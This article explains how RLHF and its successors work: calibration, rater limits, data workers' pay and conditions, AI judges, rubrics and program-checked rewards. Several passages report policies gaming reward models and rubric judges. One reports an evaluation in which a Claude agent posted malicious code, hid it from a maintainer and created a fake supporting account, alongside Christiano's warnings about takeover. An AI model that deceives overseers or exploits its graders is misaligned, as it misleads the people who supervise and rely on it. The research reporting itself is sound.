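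In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues suggested training models to help people evaluate answers that no program can check. These models may help raters find more errors, but raters then have to judge whether the models are right.

### Confidence and accuracy

A wrong answer does less harm if the model signals that it is unsure. This requires calibration, meaning that confidence matches accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe a common measure, expected calibration error, in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. It groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are correct, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are correct. The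 gaps are 15 points and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points.

The best-known evidence that RLHF damages calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after post-training. The report measured the probabilities the model gave to each answer, which users don't normally see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that in models trained to follow instructions, confidence stated in words is sometimes better calibrated than these probabilities.

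The formula for the best policy suggests one reason why the model's probabilities become less accurate. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and A is correct in 70% of such cases. The reward model has no information beyond this and always scores A 1 point higher. At a β of 0.5, the best policy multiplies A's odds by e², or 7.4, which raises its probability to 95%, although A is still correct only 70% of the time.

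Reward models also discourage expressions of doubt. In tests by Fein and colleagues, all five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Putting these words before the correct answer instead reduced the models' accuracy at identifying it by an average of 22.6%. Some of this bias probably comes from people, since the raters behind HH-RLHF also tended to reject answers that expressed uncertainty.

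Removing the "uncertainty direction" reduced all five models' penalty on expressions of doubt. A related correction targeted the low, medium or high confidence labels attached to answers. With this correction, the correlation between one Skywork model's preferred label and the answer's correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39. At full strength in another model, the correction lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, so developers would have to adjust it for each model.

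It is hard to say how well calibrated the leading models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the published reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They add that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right therefore scores higher on average by guessing, and developers who train for high benchmark scores encourage guessing.

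### Which faults could better ratings cure?

Casper and colleagues call a problem tractable if developers could solve it by doing RLHF better, and fundamental if a full solution would need some other method, though they admit that the line is blurred. They class careless raters and poor rater selection as tractable problems. The problems they class as fundamental include tasks that are too hard for people to judge and the fact that people can be misled.

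Collecting more ratings reduces only some of these errors. Suppose each rater has a 30% chance of choosing the worse answer through carelessness, independently of the others. A majority vote of five raters will be wrong 16% of the time, and adding raters lowers that rate. Now suppose the worse answer is so persuasive that it has a 60% chance of fooling each rater. A majority vote of five will be wrong 68% of the time, and adding raters raises that rate.

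The table applies the same reasoning to the faults described above.

| Fault | Where it arises | Would more or better ratings help? |
|---|---|---|
| Careless choices | Raters | Yes, with several raters per comparison |
| Missing information, as with the robotic hand | Raters | Yes, if raters can see what they need |
| Preference for agreement | Raters and reward model | Partly, if raters check facts and don't judge their own requests |
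| Errors that raters can't detect | Raters | No, unless they get expert help or a reliable check |
| Exaggerated preference for length | Reward model | Partly, with more comparisons in which the shorter answer is better |
| Wrong scores for unfamiliar answers | Reward model | Largely, with new comparisons of the policy's current answers |
| Too much training against one score | Optimisation | Only by delaying the decline; stopping earlier also works |

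Budgets limit how far even the fixable faults can be corrected. Casper and colleagues point out that a fixed budget forces a choice between collecting more ratings and more careful ones, and that long conversations are especially expensive to judge.

### Learning to game the grader

Gao and colleagues found that the policy in their experiments drifted toward outputs that the reward model misjudged. They did not expect their models to be capable of manipulating the reward model deliberately, but thought later systems might be, and warned that their formulas could then fail.

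Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work that brought RLHF into modern machine learning, now considers this an urgent danger. He told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that the risk of AI taking over within three years is high, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) in Forbes Australia. In Field's paraphrase, training gives models an incentive to score highly instead of teaching them to help people, and models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex.

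Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a task, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It then tried to hide this from the project's maintainer and created a second account that posed as an ordinary user and supported its request. The model deceived a person who stood in its way, but the incident doesn't show that RLHF taught it to do so, because companies now train such agents in several ways, often with a program doing the grading.

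According to Patel's introduction to the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects better graders to help, but only for the next few generations of models. Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

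## Who are the raters, and how are they treated?

Nobody outside the industry knows how many people rate AI models' answers for a living. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* estimates, from the size of the contractors operating in the United States, that probably tens of thousands of people do data work for the largest models, but only some of them are raters. Figures for raters alone are scarce because the same worker may judge chatbot answers, check facts and label satellite images, and most surveys count all of this work together.

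### From the AI company to the rater

AI companies buy most of this work through intermediaries. Silva's 2026 article for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, identifies at least 30 that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The list is probably incomplete because it relies on public sources such as press reports and company publications. Twenty of the 30 are headquartered in the United States, but much of the work takes place in countries with lower wages.

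Some intermediaries are outsourcing firms, such as TELUS Digital and Sama, which typically employ their workers. Others, including Scale AI and Mercor, run online platforms where independent contractors pick up projects or single tasks. Platform workers usually get paid by the task, and only if the client accepts the result.

Some of the people who rate answers from Google's Gemini work for staffing companies such as Digitive or Cynet, which supply them to GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Hitachi. GlobalLogic then sells their work to Google. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, GlobalLogic uses at least seven such subcontractors, and their workers get less paid leave than GlobalLogic's own employees, or none.

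Google and Meta have argued in court that the intermediaries, not they, are responsible for these workers. But a large client has a lot of influence over an intermediary, and Silva found that a single client sometimes accounts for 14% to 48% of a firm's revenue. In 2023, American raters working on Google projects for the outsourcing firm Appen won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google ended the contract the next year. It told the *Guardian* that it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. The timing alone doesn't show that the pay rise was the reason. Appen, which had received about 30% of its revenue from Google, cut at least 100 direct employees, but nobody has published how many contractors lost work.

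Something similar happened at Scale AI in 2025, after Meta announced it would buy 49% of the company. Google, a major Scale customer and a competitor of Meta, quickly cut ties. A month later Scale dropped 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale told SOMO that no evidence links Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities.

### Preference rating and other data work

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) is a rare recent account of preference rating, based on leaked documents and material from OpenAI's rating system. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. Some instructions are meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as human. The procedure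 resembles the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, with written criticism added.

The best-known investigation of ChatGPT's data workers, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), covered people who labelled toxic text rather than people who rated model responses. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four workers for *TIME*. From November 2021, about three dozen people at Sama's office in Kenya read passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech, and labelled them by type. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector for toxic text, which it later added to ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed that the work also helped to remove such text from training data.

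OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, of which the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama gave a higher range of $1.46 to $3.74, and said the $12.50 also covered premises, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. Three workers described a target of 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, but Sama said it was 70. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay.

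This work resembled RLHF in that the detector, like a reward model, learned from human labels to judge text that no person had read. But the workers did not compare answers, and their labels did not serve as a reward for training the policy. OpenAI hired InstructGPT's raters separately. The investigation is therefore good evidence of how OpenAI bought difficult data work at the time, but not of what preference raters earned.

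### Pay at the two ends of the market

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, surveyed data workers in India and Kenya in 2022–23. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, which the Weizenbaum Journal accepted in March 2026, reports the results. Indian workers earned $3.90 an hour on platforms and $2.20 at outsourcing firms. Kenyan workers earned $1.10 at both.

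Pay at the outsourcing firms is low, and although most of their workers have formal contracts, in Kenya these often last only as long as a client's project. More than half of the surveyed workers at Indian outsourcing firms had no social security coverage, and many in both countries lacked paid holidays, sick leave or maternity benefits. Workers averaged more than 40 hours a week, often with regular night shifts. Yet about 55% of the Indian workers and up to half of the Kenyans had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The article gives no sample sizes, and the surveys cover data work in general at about the time of ChatGPT's release.

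Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, found that workers in poorer countries had substantially worse conditions even when they did the same tasks for the same client equally well, so differences in skill don't fully explain the pay gap between countries. In 2025 the magazine *Equal Times* reported that people in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale AI earned less than the legal minimum. Scale says its safeguards keep earnings at or above local minimum wages.

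A survey by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity found low pay in the United States as well. The union represents workers at Google's parent company and its contractors. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them, and the union released the results that September. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mostly for food or health care, and 22% had at some time been homeless because they couldn't afford housing.

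The survey's organisers recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. The survey shows that such conditions exist at many American contractors, but its percentages don't reliably measure how common they are.

AI companies pay higher rates for professional knowledge. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. Lawyers, doctors and programmers do similar work through platforms such as Mercor. Much of this work is writing examples, test questions or marking criteria, so the rates are not simply what companies pay for preference ratings.

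| Workers | Type of work | Period | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, platforms and outsourcing firms | Data work of all kinds | 2022–23 | $1.10 |
| Kenya, Sama workers on OpenAI's project | Labelling toxic text | 2021–22 | $1.32 to $2 after tax; Sama's figures are higher |
| India, outsourcing firms | Data work of all kinds | 2022–23 | $2.20 |
| India, platforms | Data work of all kinds | 2022–23 | $3.90 |
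| United States, all surveyed workers | Data work, including rating | 2025 | $15 (median) |
| United States, independent contractors | Data work, including rating | 2025 | $20.50 (median) |
| United States, former bankers at OpenAI | Writing prompts and building models | 2025 | $150 |

The figures don't allow for differences in the cost of living, and only Sama's are known to be after tax.

An advanced degree doesn't guarantee a rater better pay. One worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the employer had recruited people with expertise in particular areas of biology. Except for one task, the recruits did the same work as colleagues without advanced degrees, for the same pay regardless of performance. The worker thought companies were taking advantage of people whose qualifications had lost their value on the job market.

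### Hours that nobody pays for

An hourly wage can overstate what a rater earns, because it leaves out time spent getting the work. In the American survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. A rater with the median wage and median paid hours who also waits eight hours unpaid earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour, less than Missouri's 2025 minimum wage of $13.75. Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their own pay this way, and 73% of those thought they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period.

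Training and tests add to the unpaid time. More than half of the respondents took qualification tests without pay, and a person can pass one and still get no work. Independent contractors were the least likely to be paid for training; 56% received no pay for it, compared with 10% of full-time employees. A rater in Ohio said that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it to avoid paying for it.

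Many tasks also have a time limit. A worker at TELUS described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes got paid for five. On Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, a task could expire at the limit and pay nothing. One former Outlier worker had two-hour assignments to provoke a model into misbehaving, and earned nothing if it didn't.

### Quality scores and suspended accounts

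Intermediaries score raters on speed and accuracy, often by mixing in test tasks whose answers they already know. Only 14% of the American respondents found the standards completely clear. A worker for Digitive could not get a clear answer about what data the company was collecting or why. Others had work rejected without explanation, which left them no way to improve.

A low score or an automated flag for suspicious activity can cut off a worker's income overnight. In the American survey, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker logged in to find a notice about violating community guidelines, and customer support sent what looked like a standard reply. Three months later, a manager the worker happened to know got the account restored, so the worker suspected that nobody had looked at the case before. Another worker said a colleague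 lost access to nearly $1,000 in earnings and recovered the account only after two years.

Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, said that platforms explain little about suspensions because the details might help scammers. Fraud is a problem for anyone buying ratings from strangers, but a worker suspended by mistake can't correct the error without knowing what it was.

### Disturbing material and secrecy

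Raters have to read a model's responses to requests about suicide or violence so that it can learn to respond well. Employers had asked 70% of the American respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive material. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% believed they would lose their job if they didn't sign. A TELUS worker who had watched videos of deaths and animal cruelty said that opting out of such tasks might leave no work at all. A contractor for Cynet described long days on material about mutilation, suicide and child sexual abuse, with no chance to talk about it afterwards. Employers provided no mental health support to 62% of respondents.

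GIZ's *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, links repeated exposure to such material with anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. GIZ drew on existing research and on consultations in South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The findings concern content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social media, and others who handle sensitive data. It is unknown how often preference raters suffer the same effects, but this probably depends on their tasks.

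Some of the worst accounts from Kenya also concern work other than preference rating. Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia in Nairobi for *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. Asia had spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame for a data-labelling company, then worked a second job exchanging sexual messages with people while posing as a chatbot. Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress, and the work damaged Asia's marriage.

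Sama said its workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. But all four workers Perrigo interviewed said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to keep working. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse material without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure. Appen told SOMO that people on sensitive projects could get support on demand.

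Outsiders can seldom check such statements, because most data workers sign secrecy agreements. GIZ found that these agreements routinely prevent people from reporting harm or seeking compensation. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* reports that threats in some agreements restrict workers to company-approved doctors. The agreements also make it difficult to find a better job, because raters can't describe past projects to a prospective employer. Silva notes that Amazon's online marketplace for data work checks suppliers' cybersecurity and whether their staff sign secrecy agreements, but found no sign that it checks working conditions.

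### Other people's conversations

Companies have a legitimate reason to demand some secrecy, because raters read private conversations. The prompts in Project Lily came from ChatGPT users, who may treat the chatbot as a therapist or friend. Some had asked it not to share what they wrote. Contractors don't see a user's name, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user, which can include where they live.

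OpenAI told Cox that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information from conversations before they reach the contractors. The company acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes, such as missing unusual identifiers. OpenAI instructs contractors to report any personal information they come across, though by then they have read it. Someone who works with the prompts doubted that users imagine a contractor analysing their chats. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models, but Cox's article gives no details.

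A confidentiality agreement could protect users by forbidding raters to repeat what a user wrote, while still allowing raters to discuss their pay, their workload or the effects of the material on their health.

### Why people stay

Many raters want to keep the job if it improves. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that people valued working from home and choosing their hours, particularly those with an illness, a disability or someone to care for. One contractor had gone back to online work after catching COVID three times at a campus job. A TELUS worker looked after a young daughter between tasks because the family couldn't afford childcare. A third of respondents had a disability, but very few of them had received any adjustments from their employer.

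Others took pride in the work or in their skill at it. A former victims' advocate at Digitive volunteered for disturbing tasks, reasoning that someone had to do them. Losing the work can also be hard, even when it pays badly. After Sama cancelled its contracts with OpenAI eight months early, it told the workers it no longer wanted to expose them to disturbing material. They replied that the job had supported their families. Most moved to lower-paid projects, and some lost their jobs.

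Scale AI makes a related argument, that workers should be treated as independent contractors because they decide when and how much to work. But employees can have flexible hours too. In the American survey, 45% of respondents were part-time employees.

### Organising

In May 2023, 150 African data workers voted to form a content moderators' union, according to TIME. That July, Richard Mathenge, who had labelled toxic text for OpenAI, and three former colleagues asked Kenya's parliament to investigate the outsourcing of such work. Kenyan labellers have since created the Data Labelers Association, with Asia as its secretary general. It campaigns for better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh secrecy agreements. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events so far, a membership drive in a Nairobi park.

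Workers in richer countries have had some success. Google's raters got a pay rise in 2023, and in 2024 the Alphabet Workers Union won a contract for workers at the outsourcing firm Accenture who write Google's help pages. The contract guarantees remote work and six weeks' severance pay, and bans software that records keystrokes. In January 2026, workers at Covalen in Dublin, who do AI training and other work for Meta, went on strike for union recognition and better pay.

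Organising is risky where contracts are short and clients can switch suppliers. In September 2025, the press reported that GlobalLogic had dismissed people working on Gemini after they complained about pay and conditions. Fairwork has assessed four of the 30 suppliers on Silva's list and scored all four below 5 out of 10. Only one protected workers' freedom to organise. Scale AI called Fairwork's judgements too subjective. Appen said it had since changed its rates so that everyone earns at least the local minimum wage.

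### Law

The right to a minimum wage often depends on whether the law treats a worker as an employee. In California, former workers sued Scale AI in December 2024 and another data company, Surge AI, in May 2025. Both suits allege that the company wrongly classified its workers as independent contractors and so paid them less than the law requires. Kenyan workers have repeatedly sued Sama over low pay and psychological harm. In 2024 *Intercept Brasil* reported that a platform used by Google made workers give up the right to collective legal action.

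The European Union's Platform Work Directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put its rules into national law. When the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a person's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must also make any decision to suspend or close an account. The directive covers work done inside the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters, so it can help a rater in Dublin but not one in Nairobi or Manila.

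There is now also a global standard for gig work, though it isn't yet in force. The ILO's annual conference adopted Convention 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, as Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports. The United States voted against it, and Bangladesh, home to some of InstructGPT's raters, abstained.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers online work as well as driving and deliveries, and applies to the self-employed. If a platform suspended a worker's account, the worker could ask for a written explanation and a review, with some human involvement. That would have helped the Outlier worker who waited three months. The convention is weaker on pay, since it guarantees the minimum wage only to employees and asks governments only to consider extending it to others. It has no specific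 rule on unpaid waiting or secrecy agreements. It defines a platform as a business that uses automated decisions to organise work, so it may not cover an outsourcing firm whose managers hand out tasks.

The convention takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it, so June 2027 at the earliest, and it binds only the countries that ratify. Trade unions in Mauritius were still lobbying their government to ratify in September 2026, according to *Mauritius*, a notice from BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions. In *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*, the employment law firm Littler considers ratification unlikely in the United States and more likely in many European countries. Raters in Kenya, India and the Philippines will gain most if their own governments ratify, since each country that does so has to apply the rules to people working on its territory.

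### How conditions affect the ratings

Poor working conditions can harm the model as well as the worker. A rater with five minutes to compare two long answers can't check every claim. More than half of the American respondents with time targets said the targets were often too short for accurate work.

Time pressure affects a reward model differently depending on how rushed raters choose. Suppose careful raters would prefer a short, accurate answer to a long, flawed one 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2. If half the raters are too rushed to read properly and pick at random, the accurate answer is chosen 69% of the time and the gap shrinks to 0.8, but the reward model still scores that answer higher. If the rushed half all pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, the accurate one is chosen only 44% of the time, and the reward model learns to score the flawed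 one higher.

Quality scores can also distort ratings. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using written guidelines that didn't cover many of the answers that came up. Such a target makes sense for questions with a known answer, but on comparisons like InstructGPT's, where contractors agreed with each other only 73% of the time, a rater could meet it only by guessing what the checkers would say. The data would then show more agreement than there is. A former Outlier worker complained that the company liked to call its projects objective when they were subjective.

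Raters also judge subjects they don't know well. Google used to encourage them to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to assess, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. One evaluator for Cynet, whose work included medical answers, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a model had recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder caused by some psychiatric drugs. The evaluator called this completely false. Yet a 2013 guideline from the American Academy of Neurology had listed ginkgo among the treatments to consider, based on one good trial. The model may well have overstated the evidence, but a reward model trained on that evaluator's verdict would learn to score the whole suggestion as wrong.

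Most of this evidence comes from workers' accounts. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* argues that low wages push people to put speed before accuracy but, like AWU-CWA and TechEquity, did not examine the ratings. A stronger test would be to give the same comparisons to raters with different pay and time limits, then measure how well the resulting reward models predict careful judgements.

Under time pressure, a rating can reflect an AI model's judgement instead of the rater's. Andrew Lauzon, a rater at GlobalLogic, recalled that raters working on Google's models were told to ask Gemini and move on when they didn't know something, because an hour of independent research would produce too few ratings.

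## How much of the rating is still done by people?

GlobalLogic's raters used Gemini to save time, but developers also replace raters on purpose. The three main ways are to have a model compare answers according to written principles, have a model grade answers against a list of criteria, and have a program check the result.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a child who weighs 12 kg. The recommended dose is 15 mg per kilogram and the syrup contains 24 mg per millilitre, so the right amount is 7.5 ml. In ordinary RLHF, a rater would read two answers and choose one.

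### A model compares the answers

AI feedback for language models began at Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, one of which favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

Anthropic uses its list of principles, which it calls a constitution, at two points in training. First, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, a model trained only to be helpful recommended an app. The researchers prompted it to identify anything harmful in its answer and then rewrite the answer. The new version called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers repeated the critique and rewrite four times for each request and fine-tuned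 a base model on the revisions.

Later, a model takes the rater's place. It would read the parent's question, two answers and a randomly chosen principle, then estimate the probability that each answer is better. If both answers say 7.5 ml but only one warns against combining the syrup with other medicines that contain the same drug, the model might give that answer 70%. A reward model learns to predict these probabilities, and the rest of the training is the same as in RLHF.

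In Anthropic's experiment, the reward model learned from 182,831 comparisons of harm made by another model and 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness made by people, so people still made 43% of the total. People also wrote the principles, some worked examples for the model that judged harm, and 42,496 of the requests meant to provoke harmful answers. A model wrote the other 140,335 requests.

Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human ratings of harm, and it almost never dodged a question. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the raters who supplied the older human data only had to choose the more harmless answer, which probably favoured evasive ones. For the final test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained their objections. Human raters given the newer instructions might also have trained a less evasive model.

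In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels more directly by training models in the same way on each and having people judge the results. The AI labels came from PaLM 2, a Google language model. For summaries, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to the fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate test, 88% of answers were harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training on human labels.

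The researchers estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.06 with a model and $0.67 with a person, at 2023 prices. They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out the effect of answer order. PaLM 2 agreed with the human choice on 78% of summaries, while people agreed with each other on 73% to 77%. This comparison slightly favors the model because the test included only summaries on which the human rater had been confident. PaLM 2's agreement with people was 69% for helpful conversation, and the smallest version's agreement on summaries was 63%.

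Even so, that small model could improve by scoring its own answers from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred its conversation after training 66% of the time.

A judging model also depends on earlier human work. When Anthropic had its judge reason before choosing, it used a model already trained with RLHF. Zhu and colleagues trained their judge, CAMEL, on three existing collections of preferences.

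AI feedback is unreliable when the judge can't tell which answer is better. A judge that gets the parent's calculation wrong may prefer the wrong dose. Even with reflection, CAMEL got 28% of JudgeBench's comparisons wrong. Lee and colleagues argue that the judgement of carefully trained human experts should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment. Liu, Shi and Sun describe research on combining many cheap but biased AI labels with a few good human ones.

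### A model applies written criteria

A rubric is a marking scheme for one request. An expert can write it once, and a model can then apply it to every answer the policy produces. The table shows the marks for two answers to the parent, one of which gives the dose as 5 ml. The criteria are invented, but the weights for essential, important and optional criteria and for pitfalls come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

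| Criterion | Weight | Answer with 7.5 ml | Answer with 5 ml |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct dose | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Warns about other medicines with the same drug | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids recommending an overdose | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Score (weights met ÷ total of 2.9) | | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The wrong dose lowers the second answer's score surprisingly little. An answer of only "7.5 ml" would also score 0.66, because it would leave out the warning and the calculation. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights can be brittle in this way, and got better results by showing the judge all the criteria and asking for a single score from 1 to 10.

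The method was tested on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A small model trained with these rubrics scored 34.8%, compared with 23.9% for one trained by a judge that had no rubric. Rubrics written by a model did just as well, at 35.9%, if that model could see a reference answer. Without a reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, was the judge in both training and evaluation, which may have inflated the gains.

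People can therefore supply a good answer instead of the criteria. Either one can be used in many judgements. The policy generated 16 answers to each request, so a judge that checks ten criteria separately makes 160 judgements each time the request comes up.

Rubrics can also help where the final answer is easy to check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes some that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical solution even when the result is right. But someone, or some model, has to know in advance what a good answer should contain, which is difficult for a joke or a poem. Gunjal and colleagues tried using one general list for all requests, but it missed what individual requests needed, and the model trained with it was weaker.

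### A program checks the result

In RLVR, a program would extract the number from the answer to the parent and compare it with 7.5. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, whether or not the answer includes a warning. In a coding example from Lambert's *Lecture 5*, a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers earns the reward if it returns 55 for the tenth number.

DeepSeek's R1 was the first widely documented model trained largely in this way. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an initial experiment, R1-Zero, which skipped supervised fine-tuning and rewarded a base model for correct final answers in the required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers dispute whether such gains reflect new abilities. R1-Zero's answers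 were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it did poorly at tasks such as writing.

To fix these problems, the team trained R1 itself in four further stages. The table shows the results after each stage, in per cent. AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard measure how well answers suit users' preferences.

| Version | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
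|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with program checks | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with program checks | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with program checks and preference rewards | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

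People took part in both rounds of fine-tuning, according to the longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For the first round, R1-Zero wrote solutions and the team kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some in a more natural style, a model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. The second round used about 600,000 reasoning problems. Another 200,000 or so examples covered subjects such as writing and translation, and annotators checked the model's reasoning on some of these.

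The last stage ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the final 400, because longer use could lead the policy to exploit the reward model. Most of the preference labels also came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. It compared each pair of answers four times in random order, and the team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. A separate reward model for safety learned from 106,000 requests with answers marked safe or unsafe.

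This stage produced the largest late gains on the two preference benchmarks, while mathematics scores barely changed. Part of the gain on ArenaHard may reflect the preferences of AI judges, because a GPT-4 model scores that benchmark and DeepSeek-V3 had chosen the winners using the benchmark's prompt format.

For the program-checked rewards, people supplied problems with known answers. For code, the team collected 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites. These sites don't publish their tests, so another DeepSeek model wrote new ones. The team then checked the new tests on programs that contestants had already submitted. It threw out tests that gave wrong results for correct programs and chose those that caught faulty ones.

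Guo and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning depends less on large-scale human annotation than on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. They limit this conclusion to tasks that have such a checker. Writing has no reliable checker, so for writing they relied on examples prepared with human help and a short period of reinforcement learning. They also made little use of reinforcement learning for software engineering, because the tests can be too slow.

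### When the judge is wrong

A policy trained on a model's judgements can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B to score its answers against rubrics. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers.

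The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met by the policy. With GPT-4o mini as the judge on medical questions, the whole panel rejected 39% of these new successes early in training and 65% by the end. On scientific questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

The policy trained with the weaker judge also got worse on HealthBench. Its score peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, although the weaker judge's scores kept rising.

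Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for points that were not in the answer, or counted vaguely related statements as meeting the criterion. In the parent's case, a judge might accept "take care with medicines" as a warning about other products containing the same drug.

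A better judge did not make up for gaps in the rubrics. When strong models compared answers without seeing the rubrics, they preferred the ones the model gave before this training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, probably because most criteria rewarded including something. These verdicts also came from AI models. The panel's members had agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but they may share faults that people would notice.

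Anthropic had seen a milder form of the problem in 2022. With too much training, its assistant became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers.

Errors in AI labels don't always make a model's output noticeably worse. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the reward model for summaries predicted 74% of human choices when trained on AI labels and 79% when trained on human labels, but people liked the resulting summaries equally well.

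### The division of work in 2026

Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. At least one leading company, OpenAI, still pays people to compare answers, as part of its Project Lily. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025 with unusually full documentation, was trained with supervised fine-tuning, RLVR and RLHF. Lambert says in his lecture that such mixtures are normal and that training with only one kind of reward is rare.

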